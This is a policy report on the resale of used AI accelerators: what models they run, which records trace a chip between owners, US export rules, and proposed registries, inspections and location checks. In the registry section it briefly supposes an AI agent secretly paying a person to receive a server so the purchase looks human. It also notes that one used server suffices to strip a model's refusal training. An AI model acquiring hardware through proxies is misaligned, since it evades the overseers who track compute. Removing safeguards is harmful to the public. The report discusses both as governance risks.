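No published speed test of K3 on A100s seems to exist, but results from newer chips allow a rough estimate. The cloud company Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200s, which generated 298 tokens a second for 32 simultaneous requests with long prompts, or about 9 for each. Twenty-four A100s have 38 percent of the B200s' combined memory bandwidth and 21 percent of their arithmetic speed. If the software ran as efficiently, the A100s would generate between 60 and 115 tokens a second, enough for 7 to 12 requests at the same pace. A used machine at this price could therefore run a small number of AI agents at once.

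Smaller models need much less hardware. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and needs about 640 GB of memory at 4 bits, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* guide. One server with eight 80 GB A100s has that much memory. It costs about $86,000 at the same price per chip and draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, about as much as a home electric car charger.

### How far such models trail the best

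*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. It counts an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

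Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, where the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. On some tests the gap is negligible. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. But 问舟 found that K3.1 Pro came only thirteenth overall, though first among open-weight models, in a ranking based on real users' sessions with agents.

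A gap of three to seven months is short compared with the age of the chips. An A100 from 2020 can hold the same weights as a B200 and should give answers of about the same quality, but more slowly. Speed still matters for hard problems because current models often reason at length before answering. At 9 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about three hours.

These comparisons include only models that the public can use. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

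### Software, number formats and cooling

The V100 may lose software support before it wears out. CUDA 13 no longer supports Volta, the V100's generation, so owners can't compile new programs for it with the current tools. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that programs built with version 12.9 or earlier will continue to run, and that one driver branch will support these chips until mid-2028.

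Other developers are also dropping support for Volta. PyTorch, the software framework behind most AI models, removed Volta from its newer builds because Nvidia's library of neural-network routines no longer supported it (PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*). The next release still included an older build that supported Volta, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*.

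New models tend to need new software, which is a serious obstacle for buyers of older chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide offers a ready-made package only for CUDA 13, and the vLLM settings for K3 list four kinds of chip as verified, the oldest being Nvidia's H200. A V100 owner would have to adapt the program or write a new one, as Cao and colleagues did for Llama. That takes skilled engineers, whose pay could easily exceed the price of the cluster. AI coding agents may make the job cheaper, since they already adapt existing software to other hardware.

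The A100 is in a much better position because CUDA 13 supports it and researchers still use it widely. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 in AI papers in 2026, about as many as in 2025 and more than for the H100 and H200 together. Mentions of the V100 are falling by 34 percent. Because the A100 has so many users, developers have good reason to keep their programs working on it.

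Older chips also lack newer number formats. The V100 can't calculate quickly in bfloat16, which covers a wider range of values than the older 16-bit format and is now standard for language models. The A100 can, but it lacks fast 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, introduced with the H100, and the 4-bit kind, introduced with the B200's generation. An A100 can still store weights in 4 bits and expand them to 16 before using them. This saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, so it helps more with generating answers than with processing long prompts. Hyperstack uses the same workaround to run K3 on H100s. According to a vLLM warning quoted on Nvidia's forum in *Your GPU does not have native support for FP4 computation*, the workaround may slow down arithmetic-heavy work.

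A buyer of complete servers doesn't have to find boards for loose SXM modules, but still has to cool the machines. Most V100 and A100 servers use air cooling, so they can run in a room with enough power and strong air conditioning. Some, including Core 4's cluster of 240 A100s, need liquid cooling.

Liquid cooling will become a bigger obstacle as newer machines retire. Nvidia now sells many of its chips in racks of 72, which draw about 120 kilowatts and can't run without liquid cooling. Among publicly known machines, Air Street Press counts about 100,000 GPUs already running in this family of systems, compared with 20,000 B200s and B300s in ordinary servers. If the proportions are similar among other machines, much of the hardware that retires around 2030 will be harder for a small buyer to use than the A100s on sale today.

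### Training a model needs far more

An owner who can run a model usually can't train one like it. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter because it stores several extra numbers for each one, while running the model at 4 bits takes half a byte. Training a model the size of K3 would take 45 terabytes, the capacity of 560 A100s with 80 GB each, not counting working memory.

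The chips must also exchange corrections to the weights throughout the training run, and Cao and colleagues expect the V100's slow links to delay this exchange. A reset during training can stop every chip and send the whole run back to its last saved state, whereas a reset while the cluster is answering questions interrupts only one group of chips for a while. The cluster had an incident about every six days.

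The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan by SK Telecom, a South Korean company, to run the model's main training on 512 B200s for about 70 days. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token, a third as many as K3. At rated 16-bit speeds, the 128-V100 cluster would need almost 14 years for the same work, even if its links caused no delay.

By the same calculation, the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 Solutions listed on eBay could do that training in about four weeks, or eight if the B200s worked in a faster 8-bit format. A buyer can therefore train a respectable model on old chips when this many are sold together with their network.

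Far more owners can adapt an existing model. Retraining all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama takes about 128 GB plus working memory, which three 80 GB A100s can provide. The 70-billion-parameter version needs 1.1 terabytes, or two full servers. Methods that train only a small add-on need much less memory. An owner with one used server can therefore teach a downloaded model new skills, or undo much of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

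## What records follow a used accelerator

A government that wants to find a used server and its owner has to start from paperwork. An accelerator appears in the records of its manufacturer, its first owner, an ITAD firm, dealers, tax or customs offices, and sometimes a marketplace. Most of those records describe something other than the chip, such as the server that held it, a drive from the same machine, or the pallet it traveled on.

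The table shows the usual arrangement. Courts can order companies within their jurisdiction to hand over any of these files, so the last column lists who else can ask for them.

| Record | What it identifies | Who holds it | How long they must keep it | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number and warranty file | The chip, the server or both | Nvidia and the server's maker | No general legal minimum | A customer making a claim, for its own unit |
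| Operator's asset register | The server, and often each chip | The operator | US: normally until three years after the tax return for the year of sale | Tax authorities, financial auditors |
| ITAD firm's intake list | The pallet or server, and the chip if the contract requires it | The ITAD firm, often with a copy for the operator | Depends on contract and certification | The operator, certification auditors |
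| Erasure certificate | The drive, sometimes with its server | The operator and the ITAD firm | Depends on contract and industry | Privacy regulators, the operator's auditors |
| Resale invoice | Model and quantity, sometimes the chip | Seller and buyer | US: normally three years; Germany: eight | Tax authorities |
| Marketplace data | The seller's and buyer's accounts | The marketplace and its payment company | EU: six months after a trader leaves for identity checks, five to ten years for tax reporting; US: general tax periods | Tax authorities, consumer protection agencies |
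| Customs and export papers | The shipment | The exporter, its shipping agents and governments | Five years under US and EU export rules | Customs and export control agencies |

### From the factory to the first owner

Nvidia prints a serial number on each data center GPU and also stores it on the board, where the company's management tool, nvidia-smi, can read it. An operator can therefore collect a whole fleet's serial numbers automatically, without opening the servers.

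Nvidia can match each serial number to the company that bought the chip from it, but that company is often a server maker, not the final customer. Finding the first owner may then require both Nvidia's records, which link the chip to the server maker, and the server maker's, which link the server to its customer. A repair can break this link because a replacement module has a different serial number.

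A warranty claim is one of the few ways a used chip might reappear in the manufacturer's records, but a claim is unlikely once the original warranty has ended. A dealer's own warranty doesn't add to those records, because the customer returns a faulty card to the dealer instead of Nvidia.

The number is also easier to trust on newer chips. Nvidia builds a secret cryptographic key into each H100 that lets someone verify the chip's identity remotely. The A100 predates this feature, so a buyer or inspector has to rely on the label and the number stored on the board.

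The operator's asset register is probably the best single record of a chip's early life. To calculate depreciation, accountants need only each server's cost, purchase date and disposal date, but maintenance staff usually also want to know which accelerator is in which slot. After a sale, the register should show which ITAD firm took the machine. The IRS tells companies to keep property records until the period for reassessing tax ends, normally three years after they file the return for the year of disposal. An operator that sells an A100 in 2026 and files its return in April 2027 could therefore delete the entry in April 2030, when another owner may still be using the chip.

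### What the ITAD firm writes down

Chain of custody is the record of who held an item, in order. For a retired server, it starts with the list of what the ITAD firm collected. The contract largely determines how detailed that list is.

ITAD firms that specialize in AI equipment advertise detailed records. exIT Technologies' *Sell Your Nvidia DGX Servers & AI GPUs for Top Dollar* promises sellers a report with test results and erasure certificates that carry each device's serial number. Reconext connects its software to servers while they are still in their racks. The software lists the equipment, erases the drives, stress-tests the GPUs and produces logs with serial numbers. These are sales pages, so they describe the services on offer but don't show what most customers receive.

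An erasure certificate normally identifies the drive that was erased. The sample certificate in the 2014 edition of NIST's guidelines has spaces for the drive's make, model and serial number, the computer it came from, the erasure method, the person responsible and, if known, the drive's destination. The accelerator needs no erasure, so it usually gets no certificate. An investigator could trace the drive to its server and the server to its eight accelerators, but only if another record shows which accelerators were installed.

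A stress test is more likely to leave a record of the accelerator itself, because the software can read the serial number while it tests the chip. The ITAD firm also has a reason to keep the result. According to Reconext, tested hardware sells for more than hardware with no test history.

### Where certified tracking ends

Many ITAD firms are certified under one of two voluntary standards. The nonprofit Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI) publishes R2v3, the third version of the R2 standard. Basel Action Network, an environmental group that campaigns against the dumping of toxic waste, publishes *The e-Stewards Standard for Ethical and Responsible Reuse, Recycling, and Disposition* (2022).

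R2v3 requires firms to track equipment as it arrives, during processing and as it leaves, as SERI's *Summary of R2v3 Requirements* (2021) explains. Firms can do this without following each item by its number. A firm's summary of outgoing shipments needs only the recipient's name and location, the type of equipment, the quantity, the date and a shipment identifier, according to SERI's *Summary reports for tracking throughput*. Inside the building, a firm may sort equipment by storage area instead of labeling each piece, according to SERI's *Identifying equipment with R2 equipment categories (REC)*.

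Auditors check a sample of shipments by comparing two commercial records for each, such as an invoice and a packing list. SERI's *Audit Guidance to Inbound and Outbound Transaction Sheets* says auditors may be able to trace the serial numbers of individual devices sent elsewhere for data erasure, but only "if that was a contracted process." It also lets auditors abbreviate the names and addresses of buyers who are private individuals, to comply with European privacy law. Customers who want tracking by serial number can choose a firm certified for R2v3's stricter data erasure rules. SERI says these firms can provide it, but the rules mainly concern devices that hold data.

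R2's control of a working accelerator ends at the sale. SERI's *R2 Controlled Streams* explains that everything a firm receives starts under control, including devices with unerased data and untested reusable equipment. Circuit boards count as hazardous enough to need special handling, so an A100 starts under control. Once staff have confirmed by testing that it works, they can move it to a category of finished products. SERI's *R2 Equipment Categorization* (2020) states that functioning equipment and components are "not subject to downstream R2 control."

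The chain of custody that exIT Technologies promises "from pickup to final disposition" can end at testing, before the chip has a new owner. Under R2v3, equipment can reach final disposition once a firm has documented that it works and holds no data.

An untested A100 can have better records of where it goes after resale than a working one. If the ITAD firm sells it to a repairer, the firm must check that company and document where the equipment goes next, until someone gets it working or recycles it. The firm may stop tracking the equipment at the next R2v3-certified company if it registers this part of the chain with SERI. According to SERI's *Register Your Downstream*, SERI doesn't verify what firms register, but the certified company then has its own duties.

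The e-Stewards standard is somewhat stricter about when used equipment stops being waste. Even tested, fully functional equipment remains electronic waste until the seller has confirmed a market for its direct reuse, according to a definition quoted in a list of proposed interpretations (e-Stewards, 2024). A seller can easily confirm this for an A100 in 2026. The standard covers equipment while certified companies are managing it, according to e-Stewards' *Proposed Sanctioned Interpretations* (2022), and guidance to an earlier version lists refurbishers among the possible final destinations (e-Stewards, 2020). A certified seller would still have its own sales records, but nothing in these rules appears to require an ordinary buyer to report a later sale.

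Both standards exist to keep toxic materials and private data from ending up in the wrong place. A working, erased accelerator poses neither problem, so neither standard has failed here. A regulator could reuse R2's inspection system of auditors and certified facilities, but would have to add a requirement to record each accelerator's serial number and buyer.

### Invoices and marketplaces

Once an accelerator leaves the ITAD firm, the resale invoice may be the only document that connects a seller to a buyer. Tax authorities want it to show who sold what to whom, when and for how much, but "fifty used A100s" is normally specific enough. Dealers who give warranties have more reason to list serial numbers, because without them a customer could return a faulty card bought elsewhere.

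Marketplaces have more information about sellers than about the chips being sold. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act of 2022 requires them to collect and verify larger sellers' bank accounts, contact details and tax numbers, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) page *INFORM Consumers Act*. The FTC and the states enforce the law. The FTC brought its first case under it in September 2025, against the shopping platform Temu, according to *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case* (2025).

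Sales of used accelerators fall outside this law because the FTC describes its scope as "new or unused consumer products". The National Law Review also explains that a consumer product is something people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, which hardly describes a 400-watt module for a server board. The law applies to a seller after 200 sales of new consumer products worth at least $5,000 in total within a year, counting only sales through the marketplace. A dealer who also sells enough new laptops there to meet that threshold would have to prove its identity, but one who sells only used A100s would not. The law does not cover the buyer in either case.

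Marketplaces also check sellers for other reasons, such as preventing fraud and complying with money laundering rules for payments. They report sellers to the US tax authority as well, but the federal rule requires this only for sellers with more than 200 sales and more than $20,000 in sales in a year. It would not require a report on someone who sold three used H100 servers for half a million dollars, because three sales is below the 200-sale threshold.

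European rules cover used equipment better. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms where consumers can buy from traders to collect each trader's name, address, identity document and payment details, whether the goods are new or used. This requirement doesn't apply to small platforms or to marketplaces open only to businesses. The platform must delete the information six months after the trader leaves. DAC7, an EU tax directive, also covers sales to businesses. It exempts only sellers with fewer than 30 sales and no more than €2,000 in a year, so the platform would have to report the sale of the three H100 servers. The report contains the seller's identity, income and number of sales, but not serial numbers or buyers' names.

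### Tax, customs and export papers

Part 762 of the US export regulations requires companies that take part in an export to keep their contracts, invoices, letters and other records for five years. Export officials can inspect these records. The rule normally doesn't apply when a reseller sells to another American company for use in the United States, unless the reseller knows that the sale is part of an export. It requires companies to keep the records they have, but generally doesn't require them to record serial numbers.

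Under the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR, the government filing for larger exports lists the exporter, its tax number, a contact person and the date. If a foreign buyer is in the United States when it buys the goods for export, the buyer counts as the exporter, so the filing may not list the American dealer as the exporter. Shipments that need no license can usually leave without a filing if each type of product is worth $2,500 or less in total, which would cover forty 16 GB V100s at $60 each.

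The same system can track individual items. A company that exports a used car has to report the car's vehicle identification number, but one that exports a used H100, which can cost as much as a car, doesn't have to report a serial number.

Under the EU's directive on electronic waste, if customs officers suspect that a shipment of used equipment is really waste, the owner must show that someone has tested each item and found it working. The test record must include the item's name, its identification number, the test results and the company responsible. However, the directive specifies a type number, which is the same for every A100 of the same model, so it can't identify an individual card.

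The Basel Convention, the treaty on international shipments of waste, adds paperwork. SERI's *Basel Plastic Waste and E-Waste Amendments Q and A* tells firms to presume that the electronics and components they ship fall under the convention's 2025 amendment, which extended the controls to electronics that aren't hazardous. Governments receive this paperwork in advance, but it describes the load and its route and doesn't record what happens to the equipment after delivery.

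The EU is also introducing digital product passports, which could one day give each item its own record. The first products due to get them include textiles, furniture and tires.

### One A100 from a hyperscaler to a marketplace buyer

Suppose a hyperscaler retires 50 servers with eight A100 modules each. It sends them to a certified ITAD firm with a list of all 400 modules' serial numbers, and the firm checks the list when the servers arrive. Someone later buys one of the modules on an online marketplace.

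The ITAD firm tests the modules, takes them out of the servers and sells all 400 to Broker A. It attaches the serial numbers to the invoice because it gives a 90-day warranty. R2 no longer covers the modules, but the firm's own file still links the chip to Broker A.

Broker A never opens the boxes. It sells the modules in eight lots of 50, and each invoice lists only the model and quantity. Broker B buys one lot, stores it with 150 A100s from elsewhere, and sells all 200 individually through a marketplace. The marketplace records each customer's name, payment and delivery address, but its product description could apply to any of the 200.

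| Handover | Where the serial number appears beside a name | Can an investigator still match them? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to the hyperscaler, through a server maker | In the files of all three | Yes |
| Hyperscaler to ITAD firm | In the asset register and the intake list | Yes |
| ITAD firm to Broker A | On the invoice | Yes |
| Broker A to Broker B | Nowhere | No, any of eight buyers could have it |
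| Broker B to the marketplace buyer | Nowhere, unless a photo in the listing shows the label | No, any of 200 buyers could have it |

No official has a list that traces the A100 from Nvidia to Broker A, but someone with the legal power to demand each company's files could compile one in a few weeks, if the companies kept them. After Broker A, no one recorded which chip went where. If the other seven buyers each sold 200 chips in the same way, the A100 could be with any of 8 × 200 = 1,600 people. An investigator could get their names from invoices and marketplace accounts and write to ask each for their chip's serial number, and honest owners would probably answer.

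A chip is much easier to trace backward than forward. If police seize the A100, they can use its serial number to trace it from Nvidia through the server maker, the hyperscaler and the ITAD firm to Broker A, even though both brokers kept poor records. That may help them find out how someone got the chip. A government that wants to locate chips before anyone misuses them needs to trace them forward, and one careless dealer can prevent that.

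The effect of careless dealers grows with each sale. If *q* is the chance that a seller records the serial numbers and still has them when someone asks, and *n* is the number of handovers, the chance of a complete trail is

chance = *q*ⁿ

There are four handovers from the hyperscaler to the marketplace buyer. If the records have an 80 percent chance of being passed on at each handover, the full trail survives 41 percent of the time. If the chance is 50 percent, it survives only 6 percent of the time. These figures assume that sellers act independently, but careful dealers probably prefer to trade with each other, so some chips would have very good trails and others none.

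Large sales usually leave better records than small ones, because a company spending millions on a cluster will want an inventory before it pays. Single modules and cards that pass through several small dealers probably have the weakest records.

Copying 50 serial numbers onto Broker B's invoice would take a few minutes with a barcode scanner. Broker A didn't do it because the customer didn't ask for it and the law didn't require it. A new law could require dealers to record serial numbers from now on, but it could not recover the ones that nobody wrote down.

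### Why buyers and lenders want better records

Dealers may improve their records without any law, because customers would pay for better ones. In *Carbon Connect*, Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2024) proposed a research program to make computing less polluting, partly by reusing old hardware. They argued that a used market works well only if buyers can distinguish a processor that a hyperscaler has run hard from one that an office has used lightly. The two should sell for very different prices.

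Lee and colleagues model their proposal on the used car trade, with its odometers and vehicle history reports. Like an odometer, tamper-resistant counters on a chip would track the operations it has performed. Memory and drives could also count their errors, and every part could record heat, humidity and unstable power. Lee and colleagues would also register components and collect reports of their use, with the data held by manufacturers, sellers or independent companies. They accept that a single count is an imperfect guide to wear.

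On the Summit supercomputer, more heavily used GPUs had more memory errors. A buyer of an A100 can read the errors stored on the card, which give a crude history of its faults but don't show how many hours it has run. Nobody can add new counters to existing A100s or H100s, so their usage history has to come from the operator's monitoring logs, which the operator could export by serial number when it sells them.

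An operator whose chips ran at half load benefits from proving it, so buyers may suspect heavy use when an operator offers no proof. Manufacturers may be reluctant to help with such proof because they earn more from new chips than from a used market. But Lee and colleagues argue that data center operators buy so much hardware that they can insist on the features they want. A good stress test also replaces some of the missing history, at least for faults that appear within a few hours.

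Better records for buyers won't necessarily help governments track accelerators. Buyers could be satisfied with a record of hours, temperatures and faults that leaves out every owner, just as someone buying a used car wants to know its mileage and accidents but not the names of earlier drivers. Former owners might prefer that too. The seller of the $59.7 million eBay cluster, for example, didn't say publicly where it came from.

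Lenders' interests are closer to a regulator's, because a lender may need to find and seize the chips. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan arranged for Elon Musk's xAI in June 2025. If xAI fails to pay, the lenders may take over its 200,000-GPU cluster near Memphis and rent it out until they recover their money. By McNulty's count, CoreWeave had borrowed $18.8 billion against its GPUs. McNulty points out that aircraft, which also secure large loans, have certified appraisers, a global registry and standardized maintenance logs, while lenders to AI companies have little information about the condition of the chips.

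The xAI loan carried interest of up to 12.5 percent, and CoreWeave's early GPU-backed loans cost about 8.5 percentage points more than the benchmark rate. The premium on such loans, which McNulty calls the price of guessing, also covers the risk that the borrower fails or that rents fall, and maintenance logs would remove neither risk. Much of what she thinks lenders can't see is the operations team's knowledge of which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, rather than facts about individual chips, and a cluster loses value if that team leaves.

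American lenders file public notices of their claims on equipment, which add to the record of who owns it. However, states index these notices by the borrower's name, and a notice can describe the equipment in general terms, so a search by a chip's serial number will usually find nothing. Aircraft lenders can search their international registry by the serial number of the airframe or engine. A similar index for accelerators would let a lender check that nobody else has a claim on the same chips, and would give a government the names and numbers it needs to trace them. It would cover only chips that someone has borrowed against, and owners of old accelerators have often paid off their loans.

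## Export rules and proposals to register chips after resale

US law restricts which countries and users may receive a powerful accelerator, whether new or used, but it does not require dealers to record who owns an accelerator.

### How the export rules classify a used chip

The US Export Administration Regulations continue to apply to a chip each time it is resold. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or use. A German dealer who sells a used A100 to a company in China needs a US license, even if no American takes part in the sale. A sale from Texas to Ohio normally doesn't need a license, unless the seller knows that the buyer plans an illegal export.

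Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list. The main test is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Sellers must use this speed, not the doubled figure they often advertise. The other test is performance density, which Compute Law Blog defines as TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimeters.

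The thresholds appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau, known as BIS, is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. A data center chip can fall into one of two classes:

- 3A090.a covers a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
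- 3A090.b covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A new export rule took effect on November 19, 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes to these thresholds. The table applies the thresholds using Nvidia's published die areas. The L4 is a small 72-watt Nvidia card from 2023.

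| Accelerator | 16-bit TFLOPS | TPP | Die area | Density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, PCIe | 112 | 1,792 | 815 mm² | 2.2 | Outside 3A090 |
| V100, SXM | 125 | 2,000 | 815 mm² | 2.5 | Outside 3A090 |
| L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 294 mm² | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | about 990 | about 15,800 | 814 mm² | 19.5 | 3A090.a |

The L4 is slightly slower than an SXM V100, but its die is about a third of the size, so only the L4 exceeds the performance density limit. Without that limit, a buyer could build a powerful machine from many small, efficient chips that each stay below the 4,800 performance threshold. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem and ThinkAgile GPU Summary* marks the L4 as controlled, along with the company's A100 and H100 boards.

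The A100 exceeds the main threshold by only 4 percent. Slowing it by 5 percent would not exempt it from export controls, because it would then fall under 3A090.b, which covers nearly the same countries. Wear does not change its classification either, because the test uses the chip's theoretical peak speed.

A chip's class can also change after its sale. Until late 2023, the test included the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia could sell China the A800, an A100 with slower links. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with the current one, which made the A800 a controlled chip. On paper, a Chinese company that legally bought A800s in early 2023 now needs a US license to resell them to another Chinese company.

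The classification test applies to each chip separately. The 120 V100s that could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro have a combined TPP of 240,000, equal to that of 48 A100s, but 3A090 does not cover them.

### Where a used A100 can go

The November rule requires a license to send an A100 to three groups of countries, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on, but it exempts many American companies operating in those countries. A sale to an ordinary buyer in Germany or Japan normally needs no license. A V100 can usually be sent to China without a license, but not to Iran, or to a buyer or for a use that other export rules prohibit.

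Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has considered license applications for exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The A100 and H100 are within both limits, but the B200 exceeds both. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chips, that production for China won't take factory capacity from American customers, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips. A used A100 easily meets the factory capacity condition, but the testing and paperwork would discourage a small broker.

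The November rule also covers some chips that never enter China. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chip now needs a license if the exporter knows it will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s) to companies based in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies if the use changes later, even if the chip's current holder had no part in the original export.

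The cluster of 9,600 A100s on eBay has four times that capacity, so a foreign buyer could not rent all of it to a Chinese company without a license. But 24 A100s, which can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, have only one-hundredth of the TPP limit. The limit suits a policy aimed at large-scale computing but does little about small machines that run trained models.

### What a reseller must check

An exporter has to know what the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The seller checks the buyer and other companies in the deal against the government's lists of restricted parties. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it then suspended the change until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has prolonged the suspension, sellers must now also check ownership.

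A seller's responsibility depends largely on what the seller knows. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, and a seller can't escape responsibility by deliberately not asking. Official guidance lists warning signs, such as a buyer who offers cash for very expensive equipment, refuses routine installation or gives a shipping agent as the final destination. A seller who notices a warning sign has to resolve it before going ahead. If there are none, the seller can generally rely on what the buyer says.

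This leaves a gap for resale, because a dealer in Ohio can sell A100s to an American company that tells a plausible story and then ships them abroad illegally. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

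License applications give the government more detail than ordinary sales do. The applicant must attach a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity it lists, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The application must also state the total TPP, which would be 249,600 for 50 A100s. These records are useful, but they cover only exporters of controlled chips who follow the rules, not domestic sellers or smugglers.

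Tips from insiders could help find smugglers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report export violations, had passed the Senate by May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). It would work for old chips as well as new ones, since a warehouse worker can report a suspicious shipment of A100s even if the chips have no built-in tracking features.

### Registering every transfer

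In 2024, Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of advanced AI chips. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and auditors would check the records to detect diverted chips and establish who was liable. Each chip would get a unique identifier in the factory, perhaps a fingerprint based on tiny differences between chips that are very hard to copy. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the registry could record nearly all of them when they are made.

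The proposal covered new, cutting-edge chips, but a simpler registry could start when a large operator retires old ones. The operator usually has their serial numbers, so it could report each number and the buyer's name before the equipment leaves. The buyer and seller would confirm each later sale, and the registered owner would remain responsible for a chip until someone else accepted it. A broker reselling 400 A100s would therefore have to scan them to remove them from its account.

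The registry could also add up one buyer's purchases from different dealers, which no single dealer can see. American businesses must already report cash payments of more than $10,000, including payments split across related transactions, but each business can count only the payments it receives. A chip registry could apply a similar threshold across all sellers. It still couldn't identify who was behind a purchase, so if an AI agent paid someone to take delivery of a server, the registry would show only that person's name.

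A registry limited to 3A090 chips would leave out the V100. That seems reasonable as long as V100s remain a poor way to run current models.

Congress has taken up parts of this idea in the Chip Security Act, a bill that would help exporters detect diverted chips. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) would require companies with export licenses to notify the government about chips, but this duty would not bind a third or fourth owner. A government would need something closer to a full registry to move large clusters into monitored data centers, an option that Barnett wants to keep open.

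### Inspecting a sample of chips

Owners could fail to update the registry or enter false information, so someone has to check its entries against the actual chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed inspecting random samples of chips. In his plan, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check whether the owner had broken the rules on large training runs. Governments would also track the chips so that owners couldn't hide some from the inspectors.

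The snapshots require firmware that V100s and A100s don't have. Even if Nvidia wrote it for them, an owner with something to hide could keep the old version. Checking whether an owner still has a chip is much simpler, because the inspector only needs a list of serial numbers and access to the building. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check *n* at random,

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

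If 5 percent of registered chips are missing, checking 59 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, whether the registry covers 10,000 chips or a million. If only 24 of 100,000 chips are missing, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, inspectors would have to check about 12,000 for the same chance. Random inspections are therefore much better at exposing large-scale diversion than at catching one buyer with three servers. To catch small buyers, inspectors would do better to follow up suspicious purchases.

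Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or unannounced. An owner could therefore move hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that nuclear inspectors don't give this kind of warning. An owner of used chips could also hide missing A100s by borrowing others and relabeling them. With H100s, the inspector can check for this using the secret key built into each chip.

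### Checking location over the internet

Location verification has more political support than a full registry. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a chip's reply to a server takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from that server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Using servers in several places can narrow down its location. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of this method on H100s.

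Checking a chip's location by its reply to a trusted server doesn't work reliably on a V100 or an A100. Neither has the key that an H100 uses to prove its identity, so another computer near the server could reply in its place. Even an H100 can reply only when it is online. One that doesn't reply may be in China, in a storeroom or broken, so the government still needs to know whom to ask about it.

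In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that data center operators can use to monitor their chips, including where they are. It planned to offer the software first for Blackwell chips, which have better security features for proving their identity than earlier generations, and was considering options for the older chips. The software can help operators track their own chips, but smugglers can choose not to install it.

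The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The department could choose the mechanism, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as options. Huizenga's later version, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with a study of possible mechanisms.

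In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. The successful demonstration on H100s makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for recent chips.

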